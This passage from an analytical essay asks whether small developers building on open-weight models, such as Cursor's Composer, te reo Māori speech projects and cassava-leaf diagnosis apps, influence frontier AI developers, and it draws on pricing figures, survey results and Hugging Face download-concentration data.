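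Cursor had also given up on open-weight base models. When it released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, using ten times as much compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* says ten to twenty times, and describes the model as similar in size to Opus and GPT. Ten times Composer 2.5's total compute would be about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $540 million at the usual rate.

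A sceptic can cite Cursor as proof that small actors can't shape AI without frontier-scale capital. Cursor was worth tens of billions before it released Composer 2, and it had become popular by selling access to closed models in a good editor. When it wanted to go further, it needed a frontier developer's data centres. Under the definition used here, Cursor wasn't a small actor at any stage of the Composer 2 project.

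But Cursor got close to the frontier in coding without pretraining a model from scratch, which we wouldn't expect from the sceptic's argument. Cursor also changed what a large developer builds. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on November 30 and now runs its own command-line coding tool on Cursor's scaffold, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). If SpaceX counts as a frontier developer, this is outcome (a), the adoption of an outside method.

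It is hard to say how much the Composer models had to do with SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between the purchase and the end of September, an annual rate of $4.7 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). The customers alone could therefore explain much of the price. SpaceX may have wanted Cursor's training methods too, but the purchase doesn't show what it would have paid for them. The case is good evidence that a rich company can save time by starting from open weights, but it does little to show that a small team can use them to influence anyone.

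### Whether rivals responded

Composer could also have influenced Anthropic and OpenAI through competition, which is outcome (c). But Composer 2 can't have prompted Claude Code, which Anthropic made generally available in May 2025, ten months before Composer 2 was released. Cursor's original editor might have, but it ran on closed models.

Composer's effect on prices is harder to judge. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fear that cheap open models will turn AI models into a commodity and ruin frontier developers' profit margins. That fear is about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which customers can rent unmodified. DeepSeek V3.2 was already cheaper than Composer 2, at $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens. Even if Anthropic or OpenAI cut prices soon after a Composer release, that would be weak evidence of Composer's influence,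 because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Google were also pushing prices down.

The pressure on frontier labs also seems mild so far. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's release. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, said business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, but not enough to threaten the frontier labs much (Kulp, 2026, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*). Several software companies told Kulp they were testing open models as a hedge against changes in closed developers' prices. They might also use those tests as leverage in negotiations that outsiders would not hear about.

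Product builders also can't assume that open models will keep getting cheaper. By Mozilla's figures, the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell to about a sixtieth of its earlier level over 45 months, or by roughly two-thirds each year. But in August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

OpenAI's one documented reaction to Cursor was to announce in August that it would cut off the editor's access to its models on November 12, though it later extended the access without setting a new date. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor that same month, so OpenAI was probably responding to the new owner more than to Composer.

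### Services without a large market

Public services often do work that large developers have little reason to do. Mozilla's report describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf to get a diagnosis. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so it works without a signal.

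Mozilla doesn't give the cost of either project or identify a starting model. Either team might have trained a small model from scratch, since recognising leaf diseases takes far less computing than holding a conversation. The projects show small actors doing useful work, but they don't show that the work depended on someone else's open weights.

The Cantonese model discussed earlier took about $5,600 worth of GPU time, including failed attempts at RL. For a speech project, transcribing the recordings would probably cost more than the computing. If a broadcaster had 300 hours of speech, and each hour took five hours to transcribe at $30 an hour, the transcripts would cost $45,000.

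Running the service is another expense. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. The share of projects that reached production was also 12 percentage points lower with open models than with closed ones. A funder who pays for the training but not for the next three years of upkeep may end up with a model that nobody uses.

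These services fit outcome (d) because they help people without changing frontier practice. In the Māori case, that seems partly intended, since the broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them, so a frontier developer can't simply take them to improve its own product.

### Who gets downloaded

Individual cases can't show how much of open-model use small actors account for. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It counts each user at most once a day per model. Much of the analysis also leaves out downloads of models more than a year old, to exclude old models that software fetches automatically.

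| Share of downloads (%) | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Community groups | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Nonprofits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Unaffiliated users more than doubled their share, though it has been flat since 2024. Much of the rise came after the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Thousands of people made LoRA add-ons for it, often to imitate an artistic style. Image models have no obvious bearing on how Anthropic trains Claude, so the table is weaker evidence about small actors and language models than it first appears.

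Download counts also don't show who developed a model. Some of the most popular entries have names like "yolo-world-mirror" and "dependencies", which suggest copies and supporting files. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. It repackages other developers' models so that they run on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it accounted for more than a fifth of these downloads. DeepSeek, which trains its own models, had 9.6%.

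Longpre's team partly dealt with this by crediting each adapted model's downloads to the developer of its base model. Even then, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from about 20% to more than 50%.

But the trend toward lower concentration may be reversing. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each party's share. The index is 0.25 when four developers each have a quarter of the market, and 0.52 when one has 70% and the other three have 10% each. It had fallen sharply for models, developers and countries, but began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of recent downloads.

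According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's users aren't typical. Still, a small team that chose a strong open model in 2026 was probably adapting the work of one of a few Chinese companies.
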